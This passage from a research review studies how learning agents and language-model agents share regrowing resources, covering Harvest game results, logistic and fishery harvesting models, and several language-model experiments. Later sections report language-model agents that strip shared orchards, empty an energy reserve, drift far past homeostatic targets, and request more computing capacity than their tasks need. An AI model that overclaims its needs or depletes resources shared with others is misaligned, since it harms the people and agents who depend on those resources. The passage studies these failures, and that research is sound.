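| Two entrances per room | 69 | 342 | 1.42 | 17.75 |

Agents rewarded for their own apples left almost nothing on the map. The shared reward raised returns roughly five- to sixfold, so the maps could support a much larger harvest and PPO could learn to achieve it. An inability to learn restraint therefore can't be the main reason for the depletion. The training curves were practically the same whether the agents shared one neural network or each had its own.

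Both rewards in the table are cumulative. Agents with a shared reward also gain from every further apple, without limit, and they still preserve the stock. The damage comes from rewarding each agent only for its own harvest. One possible remedy is to limit what an agent can gain for itself, as a satiable reward does, and another is to reward it for the harvests of others as well.

Results with partly shared rewards fit this interpretation. Guo and colleagues let agents pass part of their reward to one another. When agents on the open map valued another agent's reward at a quarter of their own, the return barely improved, to 70, but at half it rose to 283. On the map with one entrance per room, a quarter was enough to raise the return to 191. Guo and colleagues suggest that restraint is harder to achieve without walls to divide the resource.

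Other runs mixed agents trained on one reward with agents trained on the other. An agent did better by showing restraint when all the others did, but by stripping the patches when some of the others stripped them. The second result is the fear condition in the definition of a sequential social dilemma, and it helps explain why a group of greedy learners stays greedy. On the open map, a single greedy agent severely reduced everyone else's returns, because it typically ate the last apple in a patch.

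Other recent studies found similar results. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) includes independent actor-critic learners as a baseline in Harvest, Hughes and colleagues' version of the game. Their collective reward rose quickly to a peak, then dropped and settled well below it, with no third phase. Hardly any apples were left at the end of an episode. The agents shared the reduced harvest quite evenly, so equality scores can be high even when the resource is depleted. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) found that methods relying heavily on individual rewards performed poorly in a four-agent version.

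Tagging doesn't preserve the apples if the remaining agents harvest them all anyway. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) measured the payoffs of fixed types of behaviour in a two-agent Harvest. Two agents that sometimes waited for regrowth and never stunned each other earned about 0.3 per step each. Two agents that stunned each other and harvested everything earned about 0.06. Tagging helped in the 2017 study because it left so few harvesters in play that the apples could regrow as fast as the agents harvested them.

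The newer simulations differ from the old one. In SocialJax, apples regrow more slowly, and the beam sends its target back to a starting point instead of removing it for 25 steps, which may leave more agents harvesting. But the PPO result in the commons game itself suggests that the algorithm matters too. Depletion has recurred across algorithms and versions of the game, while recovery through tagging is better treated as a result about the DQN agents of 2017 than as the normal outcome of training.

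### Agents that know how apples regrow

Language models can read the regrowth rule in their instructions, whereas trained agents have to discover it by trial and error. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSocialJax*, tested eight language models this way in a harvest game, in teams of five copies of the same model. The prompt told each agent that only its own points counted and that a patch eaten bare would produce nothing more. The agents were not told how many points each colour and ripeness of apple was worth. Each team played five trials of at most 400 steps on the same map, and the agents could carry notes from one trial to the next.

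No team kept its orchard alive for a full trial. Most models stripped theirs early in every trial and earned little more than a simple script that ate apples as soon as possible. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, averaging 13.5 points per agent against 8.3 to 10.2 for the other models. Part of its lead came from picking apples at their most valuable stage, but it also waited for regrowth. After the first trial, one copy advised itself, "Never take the last 3 of a patch," which is the same stopping point as in the five-apple patch.

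The Claude team's restraint did not last. Its orchard survived longest in the second trial. From the third trial on, almost all copies concluded that holding back wasn't worthwhile because the others would take the apples anyway.

The experiment covered only three sampled sets of maps and rules. Its agents acted on instructions and notes and weren't trained on the game's reward, so the experiment can't show how training on a cumulative reward would affect their behavior. It does show that agents can understand how a commons collapses and still cause it to collapse.

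In another test, Claude Opus 5.5 shared the orchard with one agent from each of four other models. Claude's return fell to their level, and the apples ran out as quickly as they did in those models' own teams. Zapping rivals with the beam did not solve the problem. In one game, Claude's agent identified the rival that was stripping most of the patches and recorded that zapping it once or twice had not stopped it.

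## Limited need against limited regrowth

An agent that earns a point for every apple gives up a point whenever it leaves one on the patch, but a sated agent can leave apples there without giving up any reward.

Whether agents can preserve the resource without giving up reward depends on how their aggregate need compares with the maximum sustainable yield. The aggregate need is the number of agents multiplied by the amount each must consume per step to stay at its set point. If it is below the maximum sustainable yield, every agent can stay sated indefinitely, provided the initial stock is large enough. If it is above, at least one agent has to go hungry whatever the agents do, and agents again lose reward by leaving apples uneaten.

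### When the dilemma disappears

A sequential social dilemma requires greed or fear, and neither is present while every agent is sated. A sated agent earns nothing by harvesting more, so it has no reason to defect, and the others have no defectors to fear. The same map and apples can therefore pose a dilemma when rewards are cumulative but not when they are satiable. This assumes that agents can't profit from storing surplus food and that no agent has an unlimited reward.

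An agent that stops harvesting because more would bring no reward protects the stock less reliably than one with a motive to preserve it. In the commons game, a sated agent that wanders will eat some apples by accident, and a deficit-only reward doesn't train it to avoid them. The calculations below ignore such accidents and assume that agents take exactly what they need.

### Eight agents and twelve agents

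Fishery models often describe regrowth with the logistic rule, which the Belgian mathematician Verhulst introduced in the 19th century as a model of population growth:

regrowth per step = rS(1 − S/K)

Here S is the stock, K is the largest stock that the surroundings can support, and r is the growth rate of a very small stock. Regrowth is low when the stock is small, because little is left to reproduce, and when it is near K, because little room remains. It peaks at half of K, where it equals rK/4. Lemos-Silva, Vaz and Torres (2024) work out what various harvests do to such a stock in *Stability analysis and optimal control of the logistic equation*.

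With r = 0.4 and K = 100, the maximum sustainable yield is 10 units per step, at a stock of 50. Suppose that eight agents each need one unit per step. The stock holds steady wherever regrowth equals 8:

0.4S(1 − S/100) = 8, so S = 50 ± 22.4

The two solutions are about 72 and 28. Above 72, regrowth is less than 8 and the stock falls back to 72. Between 28 and 72, regrowth is more than 8 and the stock rises to 72. Below 28, regrowth is less than 8, so the stock shrinks, which lowers regrowth further. A stock that starts at 30 recovers, while one that starts at 25 runs out in the 13th step. The same eight agents with the same modest need can preserve the resource or destroy it, depending on the initial stock.

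Twelve agents deplete the resource from any starting stock. They take 12 units per step and regrowth never exceeds 10, so the stock falls by at least 2 units every step. Starting from a full stock of 100, they take their 12 units for 25 steps and run out in the 26th. The stock falls to 48 in the first 13 steps. It then loses only about 2 units per step for a while, but the last 28 units disappear in five steps.

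For the first 25 of those steps, every agent is sated and its reward indicates no problem. The group's harvest is steady and equally divided, so the usual measures based on what agents collect would look excellent until the collapse. Only a count of the remaining stock, like the one in SocialJax, would reveal the decline. Real fisheries can fail just as abruptly. *Sustainable fishing harvest rates for fluctuating fish and invertebrate stocks* reports that Mullon and colleagues examined 1,519 records of landings over 50 years, including 366 collapses, and found three patterns, one of which was a sudden drop to zero after years of apparently stable landings.

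For any logistic resource, the two steady stocks are

S = (K/2)(1 ± √(1 − ρ))

where ρ is the aggregate need divided by the maximum sustainable yield. The table applies this to groups of different sizes. Its last column gives the share of a small disturbance that disappears in each step when the stock is near its stable level.

| Agents | ρ | Stable stock | Tipping point | Largest loss from which the stock recovers | Recovery per step |
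|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4 | 89 | 11 | 77 | 31% |
| 8 | 0.8 | 72 | 28 | 45 | 18% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 66 | 34 | 32 | 13% |
| 10 | 1.0 | 50, from above only | 50 | 0 | 0% |
| 12 | 1.2 | none | none | – | – |

The margin of safety shrinks faster as the group grows. A ninth agent reduces the largest survivable loss by 13 units, and a tenth removes the remaining 32. The stock also takes longer to return to equilibrium after a disturbance. The fishery scientists Beddington and May found the same effect in similar models when harvesting is close to the maximum sustainable yield. An aggregate need just below the limit is therefore sustainable in theory but leaves the resource vulnerable to disturbances.

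### Chance on a small patch

In a grid world, regrowth is random and a patch may hold only a few apples, so a narrow margin is even more dangerous. Each agent in Yoshida and Man's grid simulation needs 0.03 apples per step, and the five-apple patch from the commons game produces at most 0.10 per step on average. Going by averages, the patch could feed three such agents, who need 0.09 between them, but not four.

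In practice, three agents would soon ruin the patch. If they become hungry at random moments and eat no matter how few apples are left, a full patch lasts on average only about 100 steps, compared with about 1,300 for a single agent, which is not much longer than one episode. With three agents, a little bad luck reduces the patch from three apples to two, where regrowth is much slower, and it rarely recovers. These figures follow from the published regrowth rule and are not training results. Agents that eat at regular intervals, or skip a meal when the patch is low, would do better.

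Random fluctuations also reduce the amount that a larger stock can yield. *Coexistence, extinction, and optimal harvesting in discrete-time stochastic population models* (2019) shows that in a fluctuating environment, no harvesting strategy has a higher expected long-run yield than the maximum sustainable yield calculated without fluctuations. A designer who is relying on limited needs to protect a stock should therefore keep the aggregate need well below peak regrowth, by a margin that depends on the size of the patches and the severity of the fluctuations.

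### A fixed need is a fixed quota

The tipping point in the eight-agent example exists because the agents take 8 units whether the stock is 70 or 20. Fisheries researchers call this a constant quota. The usual alternative is constant effort, where the same number of boats fish for the same amount of time and their catch is proportional to the stock. *Modelling parameter uncertainty reveals bushmeat yields versus survival trade-offs in heavily-hunted duiker*, a study of an African antelope, describes both rules. Hunters remove either a fixed number of animals each year or a fixed proportion of the population, and the proportion depends on factors such as the number of hunting days and the density of traps.

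Lemos-Silva and colleagues show why the two policies have such different results. If harvesters take a share e of a logistic stock in each step, the stock settles at

S = K(1 − e/r)

from any starting point above zero, provided that e is below r. There is no tipping point. According to *A Logistic-Harvest Model with Allee Effect under Multiplicative Noise* (2020), the best share is half of r, which gives the same maximum yield of rK/4, and the population dies out if the share exceeds r. In the example, harvesters would do best by taking 20% of the stock per step, and they would have to take more than 40% to destroy it.

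Suppose one group always takes 8 units per step and another always takes 11% of the stock. With a stock of 72, both harvest 8 units and the stock holds steady. Then an accident reduces the stock to 25. The second group's harvest falls to under 3 units while regrowth is 7.5, and after 13 steps the stock is back at 70. The first group keeps taking 8 units and exhausts the stock in the same time.

Agents that eat to meet a fixed need behave like the first group. *When Is Spillover from Marine Reserves Likely to Benefit Fisheries?* (Buxton, Hartmann and colleagues, 2014) gives a subsistence fishery as its example of constant catch, because it has to feed its population every year. The paper also mentions limited demand for a niche product as a natural safeguard against over-exploitation. Low demand protects fish, but demand can wipe them out if it stays the same as their numbers fall.

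*The Effect of Subsistence on Collapse and Institutional Adaptation in Population-resource Societies*, by Pezzey and Anderies, models an isolated society whose population grows and shrinks with its resource. Adding a minimum subsistence requirement to people's preferences made the population overshoot and collapse more severely and made the steady state less stable. Simulations of learning agents usually keep the number of agents fixed, so they leave out the population growth that produces the overshoot, but they have the same inflexible demand.

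### Need and skill together

Agents with cumulative rewards are closer to the constant-effort case, at least if they are as greedy as most of the trained groups in the previous section. They harvest as fast as they can find apples, which are harder to find when few are left. This is not enough to show that unlimited appetites are safer than limited ones, because satiable agents also have trouble finding scarce apples. A fair comparison should give both kinds of agent the same skill.

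Suppose that a clumsy agent can catch at most 2% of the stock per step and a skilled one 6%. A greedy cumulative agent always takes as much as it can catch. A satiable agent takes as much as it can catch or one unit, whichever is less. Starting from a full stock with r = 0.4 and K = 100, the stock ends up at these levels:

| Group | Cumulative reward | Satiable reward |
|---|---|---|
| 8 clumsy agents | 60 | 72 |
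| 8 skilled agents | 0 | 72 |
| 12 clumsy agents | 40 | 40 |
| 12 skilled agents | 0 | 0 |

A satiable agent never takes more than an equally skilled cumulative agent would take from the same stock, so in this model satiation can't make things worse. But it saves the resource in only one of the four cases, that of eight skilled agents, who are skilled enough to destroy the stock but few enough for regrowth to feed them. Eight clumsy agents preserve the stock even without a limit. Twelve clumsy agents get 0.8 units each, which is never enough to sate them, so the limit has no effect and their lack of skill protects the stock. Twelve skilled agents destroy it under either reward, although the satiable group takes longer.

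The group of eight also has no tipping point while its agents are clumsy. When the stock is below 50, clumsy agents can't catch a whole unit each, so their harvest shrinks along with the stock and lets it recover. This protection disappears as agents learn, because skilled agents can still satisfy their needs when the stock is down to 17, well below the tipping point of 28.

Other harvesting models give similar results. *Eco-evolutionary games for harvesting self-renewing common resource* (Das Bairagya, Mondal and colleagues, 2022) models a population in which some individuals harvest at a low rate and others at a high rate, both proportional to the stock. If the resource grows faster than the high rate, it can't collapse, although it stays below its full size. If it grows more slowly than the low rate, collapse is inevitable. Between the two, the outcome depends on how many individuals harvest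 at the high rate. *Harvesting the Commons* (Dasgupta, Mitra and Sorger, 2018) finds that an unmanaged commons escapes destruction if the population is small relative to the cost of harvesting. High costs, like clumsiness, limit the harvest even if nobody is sated.

A group whose needs exceed regrowth can survive only if it takes less when the stock is low. One such rule is constant escapement, where harvesters leave a fixed amount of stock and take only what lies above it. *Coexistence, extinction, and optimal harvesting in discrete-time stochastic population models* shows that such a threshold doesn't interfere with a population's persistence. If the twelve agents never took the stock below 50, they could share 10 units per step, or 0.83 each, indefinitely, though each would always be a little hungry. A satiable reward doesn't contain such a threshold, so agents would have to learn to tolerate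 hunger now in order to eat later.

### Patience and rivals

Holding back while hungry benefits an agent only if it values later meals enough and expects to get a share of them. Economists have studied this problem since the 1980s in dynamic games, where players' choices change the stock that their later choices depend on.

The classic model comes from Levhari and Mirman (1980), in *The Great Fish War*. Two players fish the same stock, and each takes account of the other's catch. Amir and Nannerup (2000), in *Information Structure and the Tragedy of the Commons in Resource Extraction*, restate the model with identical players. A player who catches c fish gets a payoff of log c and discounts later payoffs by δ per period. If the stock is x and the players catch c₁ and c₂, the next stock is

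(x − c₁ − c₂)^α

where α is between 0 and 1 and an unfished stock settles at 1. Together, the players would do best by catching the share 1 − δα of the stock in each period. When each maximises its own payoff and reacts to the current stock, their combined catch rises to 2(1 − δα)/(2 − δα), which is always more. With α at 0.5 and δ at 0.95, cooperating players settle at a stock of about 0.48 and competing players at 0.31. With δ at 0.5, the stocks are 0.25 and 0.14. Patience thus leads to a larger stock in both cases, but it doesn't eliminate overfishing.

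The logarithmic payoff has diminishing returns, like the concave rewards described earlier. Players in this model still over-harvest, even though another fish may be worth very little to a player who has already caught many.

Players overfish partly because they expect their rival to react. If one leaves more fish in the water, the other sees a larger stock and catches more. Amir and Nannerup found that overfishing disappears if both players commit at the start to a schedule of catches. Neither player's catch then depends on the stock, and the outcome is as good as under full cooperation.

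Sated rivals act like rivals that follow a fixed schedule. An agent that needs one unit per step takes one unit whether the stock is 60 or 70, so the others can leave units to regrow without losing them to it. A fixed need therefore makes saving worthwhile when the stock is high, although the same inflexibility is dangerous when the stock is low. This is an inference from Amir and Nannerup's result, since their players never become sated. It stops holding once rivals are hungry, because a hungry rival eats more when it finds more.

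Later work showed that the outcome is less predictable than Levhari and Mirman's example suggests. In *The Tragedy of the Commons?*, Dutta and Sundaram (1993) studied a class of such games in which players react only to the current stock. They found that players in equilibrium need not overexploit the resource and may even take too little, although their payoffs are always lower than they could be. In *Markov Perfect Nash Equilibria in a Class of Resource Games*, Sorger (1998) found infinitely many equilibria for a sufficiently productive resource. In some, the stock stays close to its efficient level for an arbitrarily long time, but with enough players, maximal exploitation is also an equilibrium.

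These results apply to players who know the rules and choose their best replies. Learning agents may reach any of several equilibria, or none. But the theory confirms that the discount factor matters when agents share a resource, as it did for a lone agent on the five-apple patch, so experimenters have to report it.

### Four agents and an energy reserve

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested limited needs directly by varying how fast a shared resource regrew. Its agents were language models acting as "prosumers", who both produce and consume electricity. In each round, an agent has a surplus of 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) during the day and a demand of 10 kWh at night. It can store the surplus in its own battery or contribute it to a reserve shared with three other agents. At night it can switch off up to 3 kWh of flexible demand and request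 energy from the reserve. Expensive grid power, called fallback, covers any remaining demand.

An agent that stores its whole surplus is still 2.75 kWh short each night, so the group needs 11 kWh per round from the reserve. The rules don't let an agent request more than its unmet demand, so an agent with enough energy can't take any more from the reserve.

The reserve follows the logistic rule. It can hold 60 kWh and starts at 30 kWh, where it regrows fastest. Heavy use and deep discharge gradually reduce its capacity. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues kept demand constant and adjusted the growth rate so that demand was 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 or 1.2 times peak regrowth. In the example above, the ratio was 0.8 with eight agents and 1.2 with twelve.

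The prompt instructed each agent to maintain its own electricity supply for as long as the run lasted, while limiting fallback and switched-off demand. It warned that drawing the reserve down heavily would reduce future capacity for everyone, but it didn't instruct agents to preserve the reserve or cooperate. Agents could see the reserve's state and expected inflow, but not each other's withdrawals. They couldn't communicate, and they didn't know that a run would last 24 rounds.

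Each group consisted of four copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3. The researchers ran ten trials for each model under each condition and measured the reserve gap, which is the reserve's average shortfall below the level of fastest regrowth, as a fraction of that level. The gap is 0 if the reserve never ends a round below that level and 1 if the reserve is always empty.

| Model | Demand 0.8 × peak regrowth | 1.0 × | 1.1 × | 1.2 × |
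|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.132 | 0.394 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.241 | 0.455 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.355 | 0.576 |

The change at the threshold is clear, since for each model every run at 1.1 had a larger gap than every run at 1.0. At 1.2, the average reserve fell below the level of fastest regrowth between rounds 5 and 7, and in 29 of the 30 runs the agents nearly emptied the reserve. The same agents bore the consequences, as over 90% of the fallback they had to buy came in the second half of the run.

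Over the first 12 rounds at 1.2, the agents requested an average of 1.21 times peak regrowth per round across the three models. GPT requested 1.04 times, Grok 1.11 times and Gemini 1.48 times. These figures don't subtract what agents contributed during the day. Gemini's agents requested about 13.6 kWh per round, more than the 11 kWh the group lacked, so they had probably contributed some of their surplus and then needed it back at night. Their net use of the reserve would then be less than 1.48 times peak regrowth.

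Grok behaves much like an agent with a fixed need. If all four agents first use up the charge in their batteries and then request exactly what they lack every night, the published rules give early requests of 1.11 times peak regrowth, an empty reserve in round 14 and a gap of about 0.58. These figures are calculated from the rules and are not results of the study. Grok's runs averaged 1.11, round 14.3 and 0.576. Steadily meeting a modest need is therefore enough to explain the collapse.

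The same calculation casts some doubt on whether limited needs are safe when demand equals peak regrowth. The reserve stays above its most productive level for all 24 rounds, as it did in the experiment with Grok and GPT, but it is still falling at the end because use has reduced its capacity. It would cross that level in about round 26. The experiment therefore shows that limited needs are safe at this ratio for 24 rounds, but a longer run might end differently. At a ratio of 0.8, demand is low enough for the reserve to settle well above that level.

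### Could the agents have kept the reserve?

At 1.2, the group needed 11 kWh per round and the reserve could replace at most 9.17 kWh. If wear is ignored, the agents could have closed the gap by switching off about 0.46 kWh each per night, out of 3 kWh of flexible demand. Once the reserve was empty, each agent had to do without the full 2.75 kWh or pay for fallback.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues computed two benchmarks to check more carefully whether depletion was avoidable. In the social-planner benchmark, a single planner chooses one policy for all four agents to maximise the group's electricity service. In the open-access benchmark, each agent maximises its own service given what the others do. With a discount factor of 0.95, the reserve gap was zero in both benchmarks at every ratio from 0.8 to 1.2. So the agents could have sustained the reserve, and even selfish agents would have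 had reason to do so if they were patient enough.

With a discount factor of 0.90, the planner still preserved the reserve at a ratio of 1.2, but open access produced a gap of 0.582. The gap shrank to 0.326 at a discount factor of 0.92 and 0.038 at 0.93, and it vanished at 0.94. The discount factor matters because the shortage arrives late. At 0.95, a loss 14 rounds away counts for about half as much as a loss today, and at 0.90 it counts for less than a quarter.

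Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that the language models behaved like impatient optimisers. They add that this describes how the reserve changed over time and doesn't reveal a discount factor inside the models. Limited planning, a poor grasp of regrowth or a failure to coordinate could have produced the same result. The benchmarks are also approximate. They assume an endless game and allow only policies that contribute, switch off and request constant fractions. The search for selfish policies could also have missed better ones.

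Neither faster regrowth nor longer reasoning reliably solved the problem. In one test, the researchers raised the growth rate to 0.90 but also raised demand to 16.2 kWh, which kept the ratio of need to regrowth at 1.2. The gaps grew to 0.63 for GPT and Gemini and 0.72 for Grok. In another test, the models reasoned longer under the original 1.2 condition. Gemini's gap fell from 0.455 to 0.102, but the other two models did not improve. The results therefore follow the ratio more closely than the speed of regrowth.

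### What the experiment leaves untested

All agents received the same prompt, and the limit on requests applied in every condition, so no group had an unlimited objective. The experiment therefore shows how agents with one kind of limited need fare as regrowth slows, but not whether agents with unlimited needs would have done worse. With demand at 0.8 of peak regrowth, agents free to take and sell any amount of energy might have emptied the reserve or maintained it for later sales.

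The study also did not train the models on a reward. They followed a written instruction, and their weights stayed fixed. A reinforcement-learning agent that ran out of energy in thousands of episodes might learn to cut its demand early or to request more before its rivals did. The study covers only groups of four identical agents, and two of its three models are small versions of larger ones.

The closest language-model experiment with an unlimited reward is GovSim, which Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. In its fishing scenario, the agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish, and each agent's reward is the amount it catches. The remaining fish double every month up to that limit, but the resource collapses if fewer than 5 tons are left. Five agents could take 10 tons each per month indefinitely, but most of the 15 models caused the resource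 to collapse. GPT-4o, the best of them, sustained it for the full 12 months in only 53% of runs across the fishing scenario and two similar ones.

No group caused a shortfall in the energy reserve at a ratio of 0.8, but the contrast with GovSim may not be due to limited needs, because the two experiments differed in other ways. GovSim used models from 2024, let them talk to each other and had a different regrowth rule. Its agents also had no set need to compare with the supply, so the two experiments can't be compared at the same ratio. The energy study's own results at 1.1 and 1.2 are firmer evidence. They show that limiting what each agent can use doesn't protect a reserve that regrows too slowly to supply them all.

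## Why agents with limited needs may still take too much

The calculations in the previous section assumed that agents with satiable rewards take exactly what they need, but real agents may take more. Training can fail to produce the behaviour that the reward favours, a language model's requests can exceed its stated need, and a sated agent can have good reason to take now what it will need later. Any of these can deplete a stock that should have lasted given the agents' limited needs.

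### Agents that don't learn to regulate their intake

In Food Homeostasis, the grid-world test that penalises both too little food and too much, hand-written rules do well. The learning agents do about as badly as random play, as Pihlakas's average scores show:

| Agent | Changing layout | Fixed layout |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 8.20 | 8.20 |
| Random | −90.75 | −90.75 |
| DQN | −91.56 to −90.68 | −88.78 to −72.91 |
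| PPO | −92.35 to −92.28 | −92.31 to −90.74 |
| A2C | −92.33 to −92.29 | −92.75 to −92.57 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −92.75 | – |

These agents' scores don't show whether they took too much, even though Pihlakas designed the test so that simple maximisers would fail it. He publishes only the total, which combines points for food with penalties for hunger and excess. An agent that starves and one that overeats can both end up far below zero.

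The totals give some evidence about whether agents overate or starved, and most of it suggests starvation. GPT-4o-mini and two of the three A2C designs on the fixed layout all score exactly −92.75. An overeating agent's score would depend on when it reached the food, so the identical scores suggest that none of these agents ate anything. In a companion test that adds water as a second need, GPT-4o-mini and all three A2C designs on the fixed layout score −185.50, exactly twice −92.75. This doubling fits neglect better than overconsumption, because an agent can neglect food and water at the same time but can't spend all its time consuming each of them.

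The random agent also hardly eats. In Food Unbounded, it collects about 4% as much food as an agent following the hand-written rules, but this apparently still puts it slightly ahead of nearly all the agents trained on changing layouts.

DQN finds food almost perfectly in Food Unbounded, so this can't be a simple failure to find food. The penalties may have made the task harder to learn. Early in training, an agent acts at random and is penalised at almost every step, so its network has to estimate returns that consist mostly of penalties. Those estimates might not capture the small difference that one bite makes. The published scores can't confirm this conjecture.

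The best DQN design on the fixed layout averaged −72.91, which could reflect either greed or a training method that works only occasionally. If constant eating earns about 20 points, as in Food Unbounded, and constant excess is penalized as heavily as constant hunger, an agent that never stopped eating would score about −73. The average would also be about −73 if one training run in five matched the hand-written rules and the agents in the other four never ate. Pihlakas did see DQN agents do notably well in 95% of trials and fail badly in the remaining 5%, so such mixed results are possible.

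For a shared resource, whether an agent eats too little or too much matters more than its score. An agent that never stops eating may destroy the stock, while one that never eats leaves all of it to others. The environment records hunger and excess separately, so publishing both figures would help considerably to show which problem occurred.

Adding an open-ended goal may make neglect worse. With food, water and gold coins, GPT-4o-mini scores −169.05, about 16 points higher than with food and water alone. The simplest explanation is that it collected gold and left both needs unmet, although the total score isn't enough to prove this.

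### Language models that overshoot their targets

GPT-4o-mini had only one trial in that suite, and it had to navigate a map. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) removes the map. At each step, the language model receives its current levels and latest reward as text and replies with an amount to consume. The paper tests GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku in ten trials of 100 steps on each task.

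In the homeostasis tasks, each need has a target level of 100, and its level also rises or falls a little at random. The model can correct a low level by consuming more, but it can only wait for a high level to fall.

Both models mostly kept a single need close to its target, so GPT-4o-mini can follow a limited goal when given the relevant numbers. Its score in Food Homeostasis probably reflects some difficulty with the map or with linking meals to penalties, rather than a failure to understand that one can have enough.

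With two needs, both models sometimes lost control, even though the needs were independent and the model could satisfy both in the same step. In one trial, GPT-4o-mini kept both levels near the target for about 40 steps. It then kept requesting units for the second need whether or not that level was low, and the level finished 227 units above the target. In another trial, it raised its requests for the second need by five units at a time, starting from 15. By step 99 it was requesting 325 units, and the level was almost 11,000 above the target. Throughout, it kept the first need within about ten units of its target.

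The rewards the model read at each step followed the inverted U of a homeostatic goal, so they fell as the level rose past the target. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that models usually do not recover once they begin to behave this way.

The supply in these trials was unlimited. In the earlier fishery example, a single request for 325 units would be more than three times the full stock of 100. A model that behaves well for 40 steps could therefore pass a short test and still empty a shared resource later.

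Diminishing returns did not reliably prevent one-sided consumption either. In another task, the models could collect ten units per step and divide them freely between two open-ended goals. Each goal earned less reward per unit the more they had collected for it, and a balanced split would have earned the most. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku soon put everything toward the first goal and ended with 1,076 units of it and 154 of the other. A hint in the prompt about the need for balance helped, but some trials still failed.

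The models were less extreme when they harvested a single renewable resource. GPT-4o-mini let the stock grow to its maximum and then took less than it could have, often cycling through harvests of two, three and four units. Claude 3.5 Haiku took too much for the stock to regrow at its fastest rate, but never emptied the stock.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several causes without testing them against each other. A model may copy the pattern of its own recent actions or fall back on maximising when it is uncertain. Its training may have added up different goals in a way that favours extremes, or long repetition may shift its internal state. Copying fits the accelerating trial well, because a text predictor would continue a series like 15, 20, 25, 30. If that is the cause, the model was not pursuing food, though the effect on a stock would be the same.

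It is hard to say how common such failures are, because the paper shows selected trials and gives no failure rates. Pihlakas and colleagues argue that averages would hide the pattern, since the failures start at different steps and affect different needs. That is a fair reason not to rely on averages, but they could still have counted the failed trials. Both models are also small and now old, so the results show that a language model can lose track of a limited need, but not whether current models often do.

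### Asking for more than the need

Even an agent that keeps track of its need and wants nothing beyond it may have a reason to overstate that need. Suppose a system has 100 units to give out and four agents need 30 each. If the requests exceed the supply, each agent gets a share in proportion to its request. When all four ask for 30, each receives 25 and is 5 short. If one of them asks for 39 instead, it gets just over 30, which covers its need, and the others get about 23 each.

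If the other agents also inflate their requests, total requests rise without anyone becoming better off. When needs add up to less than the supply, agents gain nothing by overclaiming, and too many inflated requests can create a shortage. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues avoided this problem in their energy experiment by limiting requests to unmet demand.

*Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested language models under the proportional rule. In each episode, four copies of a model shared 100 units of computing capacity. Each agent saw what all four tasks needed and how valuable they were, and made one request. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Mistral Small 4, GPT-4.1 Mini and DeepSeek V3.2. Some agents had instructions to maximise their own payoff, and others to maximise the group's total welfare.

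The main comparison was between two conditions, both with a cap of 30 units per request. The agents knew the cap's value in only one of them. Abdullah X then counted how many agents that needed less than 30 units asked for exactly 30.

| Instruction | Hidden cap | Visible cap | Visible cap and a request to ask only for what the task needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise own payoff | 0 of 256 | 7 of 256 | 0 of 256 |
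| Maximise total welfare | 2 of 256 | 16 of 256 | 0 of 256 |

Knowing the cap made some agents treat it as a target. The effect was small, about 3 percentage points with the selfish instruction and 5 with the other, and one sentence in the prompt removed it. But it shows that the wording of a limit can raise an agent's request even when the agent's need and the allocation rules stay the same.

When there was no cap, GPT-4.1 Mini overclaimed far more if told to maximise total welfare than if told to be selfish. Its mean overclaim ratio, which measures how far requests exceeded true needs, rose from 0 to 0.64, and allocation efficiency fell from 0.997 to 0.825. Some agents reasoned that serving the whole group justified requesting enough to cover the group's demand, but when four agents each do this, they crowd one another out.

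The selfish agents, not the group-minded ones, kept to their needs. The proportional rule would have rewarded a selfish agent for overclaiming whenever capacity was short, but this model did not exploit that. A group-minded agent had no clear limit of its own, because the group needs much more than a single agent's task does. Whether a limited need restrains an agent may therefore depend on whether the agent considers its own need or the group's.

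Other rules reduced the overclaiming by the same model under the welfare instruction:

| Rule | Overclaim ratio | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 0.639 | 0.825 |
| Hidden cap | 0.022 | 0.958 |
| Visible cap | 0.071 | 0.903 |
| Visible cap and a request to ask only for the need | 0 | 0.930 |
| Congestion pricing | 0.036 | 0.968 |

Asking agents to request only what they needed eliminated overclaiming but did not produce the most efficient allocation. Congestion pricing, which makes units more expensive when demand is high, left a little overclaiming but did better overall.

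Abdullah X found GPT-4.1 Mini's overclaiming only after the planned analysis and treats it as a hypothesis for further study. Each episode also lasted only one round, so the agents could not learn that overclaiming benefits them or see it reduce the stock. The experiment therefore measures a first reaction to a shared supply, not the effects of repeated competition.

### Storing food for tomorrow

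In both experiments, agents that took more than they needed were arguably making a mistake. But an agent can also take more than it needs today because it will be hungry again tomorrow, and this may be its best option.

Suppose that an agent has eaten enough for today and will need one apple tomorrow. One apple is left on the patch. If the agent leaves it there, the apple survives the night with probability p and grows a second one beside it. Otherwise a rival takes it and the patch is dead. The drive is the square of the number of apples by which the agent misses its set point, and the example ends after the second day. Without discounting, three kinds of agent would compare their options as follows:

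| Agent | Takes the apple | Leaves the apple | Leaves it if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reward of 1 per apple | earns 1 | earns 2p on average | p is above 0.5 |
| Penalised for hunger only, can store an apple | no hunger | average penalty of 1 − p | p is 1 |
| Penalised for hunger and excess, cannot store | penalty of 1 for overeating today | average penalty of 1 − p | p is above 0 |

With p at 0.8, the agent with the unlimited reward leaves the apple to regrow, and the agent with the limited need and a store takes it. The second apple explains the difference. It is worth waiting for if every apple pays, but an agent that needs only one gains nothing from a second and only runs the risk of losing the first. (At p = 1 it has no preference.)

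The example is exaggerated because it stops after two days. If it went on, the second apple would feed the agent on the third day, and regrowth would be valuable to this agent too. Still, a limited need makes a certain supply more attractive than a growing one, and an agent can make its supply more certain by storing food.

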